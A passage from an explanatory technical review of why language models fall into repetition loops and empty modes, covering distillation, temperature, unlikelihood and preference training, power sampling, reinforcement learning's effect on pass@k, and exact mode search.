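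| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ-32B's output | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

*Distillation* trains a student model on text written by a stronger teacher model. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would pick the same tokens under greedy decoding and loop just as often. The smallest OpenThinker3 loops in 30% of its responses and its teacher in only 4%, so most of the student's loops must come from some difference between the two. We can't run this test on human text, because we can't decode a human writer greedily to see whether the true distribution also loops.

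Loops were also more common on hard problems. Pipis and colleagues compared the problems that a model solved most and least often at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, the smallest OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. This is what we would expect if loops start where the student has learned least. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They looped more on the easy problems because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it.

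Studies disagree on whether model size affects looping. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles, and found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. The Qwen3 models they tested with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 29%, 27% and 31% of the tasks, respectively. They conclude that looping is caused by the way models generate text, not by a lack of capacity.

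However, these totals combine two opposite trends. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, while loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Statement loops also became rarer with size among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Duan and colleagues' results therefore give some support to the idea that better learning prevents statement loops, but the rise in digit loops needs another explanation. Among agents, which act over many steps instead of writing one answer, *TIDE* (2026) also found fewer loops in the larger models of a family.

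### When the student can't tell which step is right

Pipis and colleagues explain why a student that has learned imperfectly goes in circles instead of just making other mistakes. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the beginning with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to imitate because it is the same move in every proof. The correct step varies. Suppose the student can tell only that it is one of five equally likely steps.

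Training on the teacher's text minimizes the student's average surprisal at the teacher's choices, which here is

$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The teacher resets with probability $p$, and the student can't distinguish between $n$ possible steps. The student gives resetting a probability of $q_0$ and step $i$ a probability of $q_i$. These probabilities must add up to one, and under that constraint the average surprisal is lowest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

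$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

This is their Proposition 3.1. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the student resets with probability 0.30 and takes each of the five steps with probability 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the teacher moves forward every time, while the student resets, arrives at the same point and resets again. If the student had narrowed the choice to two steps, each would have probability 0.35 and the student would move forward, though often in the wrong direction. With three or more steps to choose from, the student still resets, because each step is less likely than a reset.

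More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because these are the best probabilities for a student that can't tell the steps apart. They match the teacher's average behavior, since the teacher resets 30% of the time and chooses each of the five steps 14% of the time. The probabilities resemble those for low-entropy distractors, where one bad output is more likely than each of many good ones. But the teacher has only one good step at this point, and the student gives probability to the other four because it can't tell which one is right.

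In one AIME problem, 12 letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains a G. The smallest OpenThinker3 model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut this response off just before the final loop and drew 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing an idea that the solution needs, compared with one of the student's.

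### The star-graph experiment

Real proofs don't come with a list of possible steps, so Pipis and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial puzzle. Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph in which five chains of nodes run out from a root node, each ending in a leaf. A separate start node leads to the root. The prompt lists the graph's edges and gives the start node and a leaf as the goal. The node labels change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to work out the route from the listed edges.

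The training examples are random walks from the start to the goal. At each node, the walk moves one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The walk is easy to learn along a spoke, where each node has only one way forward, but at the root the model must predict which of the five spokes ends at the goal. Earlier research found that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice, so the root is the situation in Proposition 3.1.

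A model with 85 million parameters looped much as predicted. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of the puzzles. Picking a spoke at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter spokes, the same model learned to choose well at the root, and the loops essentially disappeared.

On a version with short spokes, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per puzzle and a one-layer model about 53 times. So a student may fail to tell the steps apart because training can't find the solution, as with the long spokes, or because the student is too small to represent it well. The second reason would explain why smaller models in the same family loop more.

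### The same mistake again

In a second version of the puzzle, no choice is hard to learn. The teacher starts at the root, picks a spoke at random and follows it to the leaf. If the leaf isn't the goal, the teacher returns to the root and tries again. A perfect student would give each spoke a probability of 0.2, and the trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05.

These small errors are a problem because they persist. The model's most likely option at the root stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time, so greedy decoding kept returning to one or two spokes. It reached the goal in 44% of the puzzles, and it visited the most common spoke in each attempt about 12 times on average. Even the second most likely option stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second option, so the model can't have been copying its own earlier choice, and at least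 some of the persistence must come from what it learned.

It is debatable whether this counts as an error in learning, because a perfect student's five probabilities would be exactly equal, and a greedy decoder that breaks ties in a fixed order would also take the same spoke forever. The repetition comes partly from the teacher, which picks a spoke without regard to which ones it has already tried. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher shift probability from visited spokes to unvisited ones, by 0.1 per visited spoke, the new student never repeated a spoke under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle.

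The two mechanisms can also combine. In a puzzle with ten spokes, the teacher takes the correct spoke 50% of the time and each of four particular wrong spokes 12.5% of the time. Suppose a student can't tell the spokes apart, tries one and finds that it's wrong. The student can now recognize that spoke, and the best probability it can assign to it is the teacher's 12.5%. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the only spoke the student has reason to think is wrong. In the experiment, greedy decoding solved 15% of these puzzles, while sampling at a temperature of 1 solved 79.8%.

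On an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, the smallest OpenThinker3 similarly made an error, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same error again, several times. At a temperature of 0.7, all 50 of the teacher's continuations from the first contradiction escaped the loop, but only 19 of the student's did.

### How a loop hardens

Both mechanisms explain how a loop starts. The feedback that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 then makes the loop harder to leave. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this effect in 11 more recent models by giving them text that repeats one passage up to 200 times in a row. They could calculate the probability that a loop continues for several more rounds by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in those rounds, without waiting for a model to loop.

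The odds of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, kept rising slowly after that. In the model with the weakest effect, the typical token had a probability of about 99.75% at 200 copies. If every token in a 20-token sentence were that likely, sampling would break out of the loop about once in 20 rounds. For the model with the strongest effect, the same calculation gives about once in three million rounds.

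Pipis and colleagues reproduced this feedback in the star graph by replacing one training walk in 1,000 with one that goes back and forth between the start and the root forever. The change made almost no difference early in a walk. But with each return to the root, the model's probability of resetting again climbed toward 1, whereas without the change it had stayed near 0.3.

A perfect student would do this too. An ordinary walk has a probability of about 0.00006 of going from the start to the root seven times and resetting after each of the first six visits, while a looping walk always does so. By Bayes' rule, a walk that has done this has a 94% probability of being a looping one, even though only one walk in 1,000 loops. So the feedback needn't be an error. The learning error gets the student into the loop often enough for the feedback to matter.

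Loops in reasoning models also begin before the words repeat. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal state and found that the text kept returning to the same few groups while its wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before exact repetition began. A long circular passage can make even a better model get stuck. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student late in the divisibility problem, after several rounds of circling, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck.

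### Why temperature stops loops but leaves answers too long

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. In the example with five indistinguishable steps, resetting is about 2.1 times as likely as any one step. A temperature of 0.2 raises that ratio to the fifth power, or about 45, so the student moves forward on only 10% of its visits. At a temperature of 1, it moves forward on 70%, and long loops become rare.

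But it still can't distinguish the right step from the other four. In one version of the star graph, the teacher takes the correct spoke on half of its visits to the root and sometimes explores a wrong one. A student that can't tell the spokes apart takes the correct one on 14% of its visits, so it needs about seven visits on average to choose correctly, compared with two for the teacher. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's walks had an average length of 67.4, against 24.6 for a perfect student, and it reached the goal within its token limit in 72% of the puzzles.

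When the errors were small, as in the version where any spoke was acceptable, raising the temperature was enough. At a temperature of 1, the student solved about 99% of the puzzles, and its walks averaged 29.6 steps, close to the teacher's 29.9. Real reasoning models look more like the harder case. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models rarely loop, but they still write much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

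Other kinds of randomness may help in the same way. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a language model that controlled an agent and often repeated the same series of actions. Settings with more of these loops had lower success rates, and there were fewer loops when random errors were added to the model's observations.

### Training against repetition

If the learned probabilities are at fault, the natural remedy is to change them. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the standard training objective. It rewards a model for its probabilities as a whole and gives no special weight to which token comes first, though greedy decoding and beam search depend on exactly that. It also trains the model only on human text, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Their *unlikelihood training* adds a penalty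 for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

$$-\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-p(c\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

In the simplest version, $C$ contains every token that has already occurred in the text, except the true next token. In a second version, the model writes continuations during training and is penalized for tokens in phrases it has already used.

Using both versions together cut the share of four-word phrases in a continuation that were repeats from 44% to 6% under greedy decoding and from 52% to 1.3% under beam search. The share in human text was 0.6%. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam search text to the old model's 82% of the time.

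This success doesn't prove that the old probabilities were wrong. Suppose only two words can come next, and the one that has already occurred is correct half the time. If the standard objective and the penalty have equal weight, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 1/3 instead of the true 1/2. So unlikelihood training teaches a useful bias against repetition, even where repetition would be right. In the experiment, the model's perplexity on human text worsened slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72.

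*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published by the model developer Liquid AI in July 2026, describes a newer, more selective method that trains only the token that starts a loop. The developers let a model write until it loops, find the first token of the first repeat, and train the model to prefer up to 20 of its own alternatives at that position. The share of responses that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

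Before this training, the company's model scored better on benchmarks at higher temperatures, but afterwards it did best close to greedy decoding. So randomness seems to have helped mostly by avoiding loops, which is good evidence that the model's most likely tokens were otherwise sound. Liquid AI stopped training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in just 35% of cases, because training longer often created new loops. *Jais 3* (2026) reports using the same method on six Arabic-centered models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters.

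Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove loops. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses under greedy decoding, and a version with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45%. The way training assigns rewards may matter. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a Qwen3 model for meeting a list of criteria, and found that giving the rewards step by step reduced looping from 48.1% to 26.5% of responses. However, it defined loops much more loosely than Pipis and colleagues did, counting any response with more than 20 phrases of self-correction.

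### Agents that repeat their actions

An agent can get stuck repeating the same action. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count an action as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. In one example, an agent exploring a grid of servers searches for an unvisited one three times and gets the same server each time, because it never marks that server as visited.

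An agent running Qwen3-8B, an open model, looped in 29.0% of test tasks with its full history in context and in 57.3% when summaries replaced the earlier steps. Missing information explains part of the increase. When the researchers deleted the record of the latest call from the agent's history, the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in place. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim. When the researchers blocked repeated calls, the agent still attempted them about as often as before.

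Chen and colleagues also use the model's own failures to reduce looping. They pair each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, then train the agent to prefer the loop-breaking action at the point where it looped. This needs no human labels or information about whether the task succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than five. Training on the loop-breaking actions alone reduced the share of tasks with loops only to 37.7%, so the agent also had to learn which actions to avoid.

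Reducing loops didn't always improve success rates. After training, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, while the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 37.7% to 44.8%. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider range of tasks also looped less in four other test environments, but its success rate fell in two of them, from 7.0% to 5.8% and from 3.5% to 1.5%. Proposition 3.1 suggests that this happens because training an agent not to reset removes the easy action, but the agent may still be unable to tell which of the remaining actions is right.

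## The view that the most likely answer is often the best one

Liquid AI's results suggest that probability can be a good guide to quality when degenerate outputs don't interfere. One reason is that there are usually many ways to get something wrong, so the probability of an error is split among them and each one is unlikely.

Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with good 100-word stories in which each word has a 0.1 chance of a spelling mistake. A perfect model of these stories would make ten mistakes per sample on average, and only about 2.7 samples in 100,000 would have none, since $0.9^{100}\approx 0.000027$. (They give this figure as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance of misspelling all 100 words.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. This is the opposite of a low-entropy distractor, because the bad outputs are the varied ones.

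The most likely spelling can be correct even when most words are misspelled. If a model misspells 60% of its words, and each word has 20 equally likely misspellings, then each misspelling has a probability of 0.03 and the correct spelling has 0.4. Sampling at a lower temperature also reduces mistakes, without going all the way to the mode. In the original example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the average from ten mistakes to about 1.2 if each word has one possible misspelling, and to about 0.12 if each has ten equally likely ones.

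### Chess models that outplay their training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained three small models to predict the next character in records of human chess games from Lichess. One model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players up to 1300, and the third's from players up to 1500. The records contained the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500.

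Under these assumptions, plain sampling can't outperform the best player in a group, because a model that copies the group exactly only matches its average. A low temperature turns the copy into a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time, and each has a different mistake they make the rest of the time. The model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2, so greedy decoding always plays the best move, though each player usually misses it. But if all three players make the same mistake, it has a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding always plays it and does worse than any of the players.

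In games played by the 1000 model, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote removes occasional blunders. Several language models also answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures.

The 1500 model did not outperform its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data had too little variety. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. A weak player may play like a stronger one with random mistakes added, while better players may share more of their mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but three models are little evidence, and a small model that isn't given the board position might have reached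 its limit near 1500.

### Sharpening whole sequences

Lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time, so it can miss a likely sequence that has an unlikely start, just as greedy decoding missed "The dog has". Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the probabilities of whole sequences instead:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

They call this the *power distribution* and mostly use $\alpha=4$. Suppose a model has only three possible outputs. One begins with step A, which has a single continuation, and the other two begin with step B.

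| Output | Original probability | Temperature of 0.25 | Power of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| B and one continuation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| B and the other continuation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

At the first step, a low temperature favors B because B's total probability of 0.6 is higher than A's 0.4. The power distribution favors A because $0.4^4$ is greater than $0.3^4+0.3^4$. Karan and Du think this matters for reasoning, where an early choice can have a high total probability but lead only to continuations that are each unlikely. As $\alpha$ grows, the power distribution concentrates on the mode.

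Nobody can sum over all sequences, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the algorithm picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. The new version $y'$ replaces the old version $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

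where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. The algorithm does this ten times per block, which Karan and Du estimate takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The standard algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times, then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained this way on competition math, they report these scores:

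| Method | Competition math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning in math and science and beat it in programming, without any training. But on the math problems, lowering the temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The largest lead over reinforcement learning was 73.2% to 13.4%, in programming with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but part of that gap exists because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

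Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical samplers don't reach the power distribution. The samplers mostly keep whichever candidate is more probable, and simpler ways to do that work about as well. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with Power-SMC. It scored 67.2% when they drew several low-temperature samples and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, and 70.0% when they kept the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens.

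They then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers, which the power distribution favors. The instruction-tuned version scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. So favoring likelier text helped the base model partly because the samplers were far from matching the power distribution.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

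If power sampling can nearly match reinforcement learning, perhaps the training mainly makes the base model's likely answers likelier. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it equals

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

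Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the math benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

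Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school math problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already write, but doesn't teach it new ones.

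Yuan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the falling average can hide progress. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team trained only on problems with no successful attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

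They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems were lost. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports corresponding figures for GRPO of 5.4% newly solved and 6.3% lost. Some of the new successes may be chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The experiment with restricted training is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems.

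GRPO has trouble learning from hard problems because it works by comparing attempts. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a few problems near the limit of their ability, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions increased the number of problems a model could solve.

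Sharpening and learning something new are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new abilities to more reliable steps in a long chain of reasoning. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts and has an 18% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256. At 0.95 per step, it succeeds in 36% of single attempts, so it often solves a problem it almost never solved before, even though it could already do each step most of the time.

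A more direct test is to measure how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning sharpening can reproduce. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and raised its accuracy on 120 AIME contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling from the base model brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding on these problems, and about twice as many responses ended in repetition as with standard sampling. On the easier MATH500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three models. Karan and Du's results look much better partly because they measured gains from plain sampling. By that measure, their method recovers 87% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, but this falls to 61% when gains are measured from low-temperature sampling.

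Zhang, Lu and colleagues then let the base model write, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on the AIME problems. Starting every response with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone recovered 35% of the gain. Also using the base model's most likely tokens at the later points of disagreement raised the recovery to only about half of the gain.

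Reinforcement learning had therefore changed which token was most likely at a few important points, which lowering the temperature can't do. Sharpening whole sequences can change it, as it did for step A, but power sampling missed most of these useful choices. The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, so better accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage.

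These experiments used fairly small open models, mostly on math. They show that a sharper base model accounts for part of what reinforcement learning does, but they don't show how much larger models can learn from longer training. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

### One right answer, and errors that scatter

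A math problem has one right answer, but a model can reach it through many texts, so the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it. *Self-consistency*, a common way to estimate the most probable answer, samples several solutions and chooses the most frequent final answer. It is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise.

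The most likely answer may not be the one in the most likely text. Suppose three solutions with probability 0.2 each reach the right answer, one with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong answer, and many others share the remaining 0.1. The right answer wins a vote by 0.6 to 0.3. If we raise each solution's probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer wins by 0.0081 to 0.0048.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They sampled eight solutions per problem and compared an equal vote with one weighted to match the power distribution with $\alpha=4$. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, on olympiad math with a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% from a single sample. In a representative case, the weighting raised the average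 share of the right answer from 43.3% to 46.4%, but raised the share of the strongest wrong answer more. Whole solutions can differ enormously in probability, so such weights may give the most likely of the eight almost the entire vote.

Voting on answers avoids this, but the right answer must still be more common than any single wrong one. For an open-ended request such as a story, identical refusals can still win because the stories all differ. Even when only one answer is right, voting can fail. A right answer with a probability of 30% wins if 20 wrong answers share the rest equally, but loses if a common misconception gives one wrong answer a probability of 40%. Extra samples make either result more certain. Training can also strengthen such an error. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), sharpening helps on easy problems, but on problems at the edge of a model's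 ability, reinforcement learning with few attempts can make the model settle on the wrong answer.

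## What exact search and controlled training show

Beam search and power sampling only approximate a model's mode, its single most probable output, so we can't judge the mode from their results. To learn whether better training would get rid of bad modes, researchers found the exact modes of several models and trained models on data whose contents they controlled. The results suggest that learning errors cause many of the empty modes, so better learning would help, but that junk in the training data can also cause bad modes.

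### How to find the exact mode

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is certain to find the mode of a neural machine translation (NMT) system, meaning its most probable translation of a given sentence. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but the search can skip most of them because adding a token never makes a translation more probable.

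The algorithm starts from the translation that beam search finds and records its probability. It then searches depth-first, building translations token by token and following one branch to its end before trying the next. When a partial translation becomes less probable than the most probable complete one so far, the algorithm drops it and every translation that begins with it. When no branches remain, the most probable complete translation found is the mode.

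Exact search is feasible because it has to extend only a limited number of beginnings. If the best complete translation so far has probability $\gamma$, at most $1/\gamma$ beginnings of a given length can have a probability of $\gamma$ or more, because the probabilities of all beginnings of that length add up to at most one. For the headline about bombs in Thailand, the empty line has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so the algorithm never has to extend more than about 2,700 beginnings of any one length.

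Beam search can return a bad translation for two reasons. Either it missed a better translation that is more probable under the model, which is a *search error*, or the bad translation is the more probable one, which Stahlberg and Byrne call a *model error*. Exact search makes no search errors, so a bad result must come from the model's probabilities. But the term "model error" assumes that a perfect model would give the better translation the higher probability, which Yoshida disputes. Settling this also requires knowing the true probabilities or controlling the training data.

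### Empty modes in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and searched for its most probable German translation (the mode) of each of 2,169 English sentences. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
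| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search did well only because it often missed the mode, the model's most likely output. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always an empty output.

A larger and more carefully optimized Transformer assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences, and its beam search translations were also better, at 31.7 BLEU. This suggests that better learning helps, but the two systems differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

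The effect of wider search also depends on the task. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) used the same type of model to compare translation, which allows many right answers, with grammar correction, which allows few. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, and even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences. In grammar correction, quality leveled off at a width of about 10, and wider beams always found the mode. The model gave its most likely correction a probability of 40% on average.

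Every explanation of bad modes predicts this pattern. When there are few right answers, an empty line is unlikely to be more probable than they are, whether its probability comes from noisy data or a learning error. The mode is also closer to a typical output, which Meister and colleagues expect to be good.

### Other models and other bad modes

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on a Chinese–English translation system and four language models. They gave a version of GPT-2 the first four sentences of a story to finish, and gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions.

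| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty output, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation system | 57.7% | about 1 |
| GPT-2, tuned on stories | 28.7% | 4 to 5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 0.18 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.025 |

An empty continuation isn't necessarily an error for LLaMA-7B, because its training data came from the web, where a text may simply end. Alpaca and Guanaco were trained on examples with full responses, which made empty outputs much less probable, but an empty output was still the mode for some prompts, mostly open-ended ones. Alpaca's mode was empty when the prompt asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, but was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when the prompt asked it to recite the Declaration of Independence.

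The translation system's most likely output was empty more often for longer sentences. This happened because the probability of an empty output fell only slightly with length, while the probability of each good translation fell much faster. The pattern fits Yoshida's account of low-entropy distractors, but it would also appear if a learning error gave every sentence about the same small chance of an empty translation.

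The models that followed instructions also had bad modes that weren't empty. Some of LLaMA-7B's modes repeated the prompt, and some of Guanaco's were just a phrase from it. When Yoshida blocked empty outputs from LLaMA-7B and searched again, 17.2% of the modes were a LaTeX command that closes a block of code. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output", which appears 28 times in its 52,000 training examples, or about once in every 1,900. The tag is good evidence for the distractor explanation because we know this junk was in the training data.

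### Modes of a fixed length

If short outputs are the main problem, one can search for the most probable output of a chosen length. Setting a minimum length isn't enough. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They completed the fixed-length search for only 48.3% of the sentences, because they stopped any search that took more than a day.

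Yoshida and colleagues published the fixed-length modes for lengths of up to 12 tokens. For ten randomly chosen source sentences with an empty overall mode, Yoshida judged eight of the 12-token modes grammatical. The others mostly seemed too short to fit everything in the source. All 30 fixed-length modes in a random sample from the story model were grammatical and relevant. In a story about a girl with a new telescope, the overall mode was empty, but the 12-token mode was "Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky," which was about a third as probable as the empty output.

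The wrong length can still change the meaning. In another story, a girl's parents tell her she can pick a puppy for her birthday. The five-token mode is "Kaylee cried," while the nine-token mode is "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy."

Searching for longer outputs took too much computation because they have low probabilities, so the algorithm can drop far fewer beginnings. If the best 30-token translation has a probability of one in a billion, the algorithm could have to keep up to a billion beginnings of each length.

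Twelve tokens also leave little room for a loop, so these results don't rule out repetition in longer texts. Yoshida suggests that loops are rarely the mode when the length is free, because the text must also end, and each repetition makes an ending less likely. Beam search can fall into a loop because it doesn't account for how unlikely an ending will become. Fixing the length at several hundred tokens could remove this penalty on loops by forcing the text to continue.

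### Training on data without empty outputs

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty sentence from 4.5 million English–German pairs before training. They translated 200 sentences in each direction with a beam width of 512, which is close to an exact search for this purpose. About half of the outputs were empty. The models must therefore have learned to give empty translations some probability even though the training data contained none.

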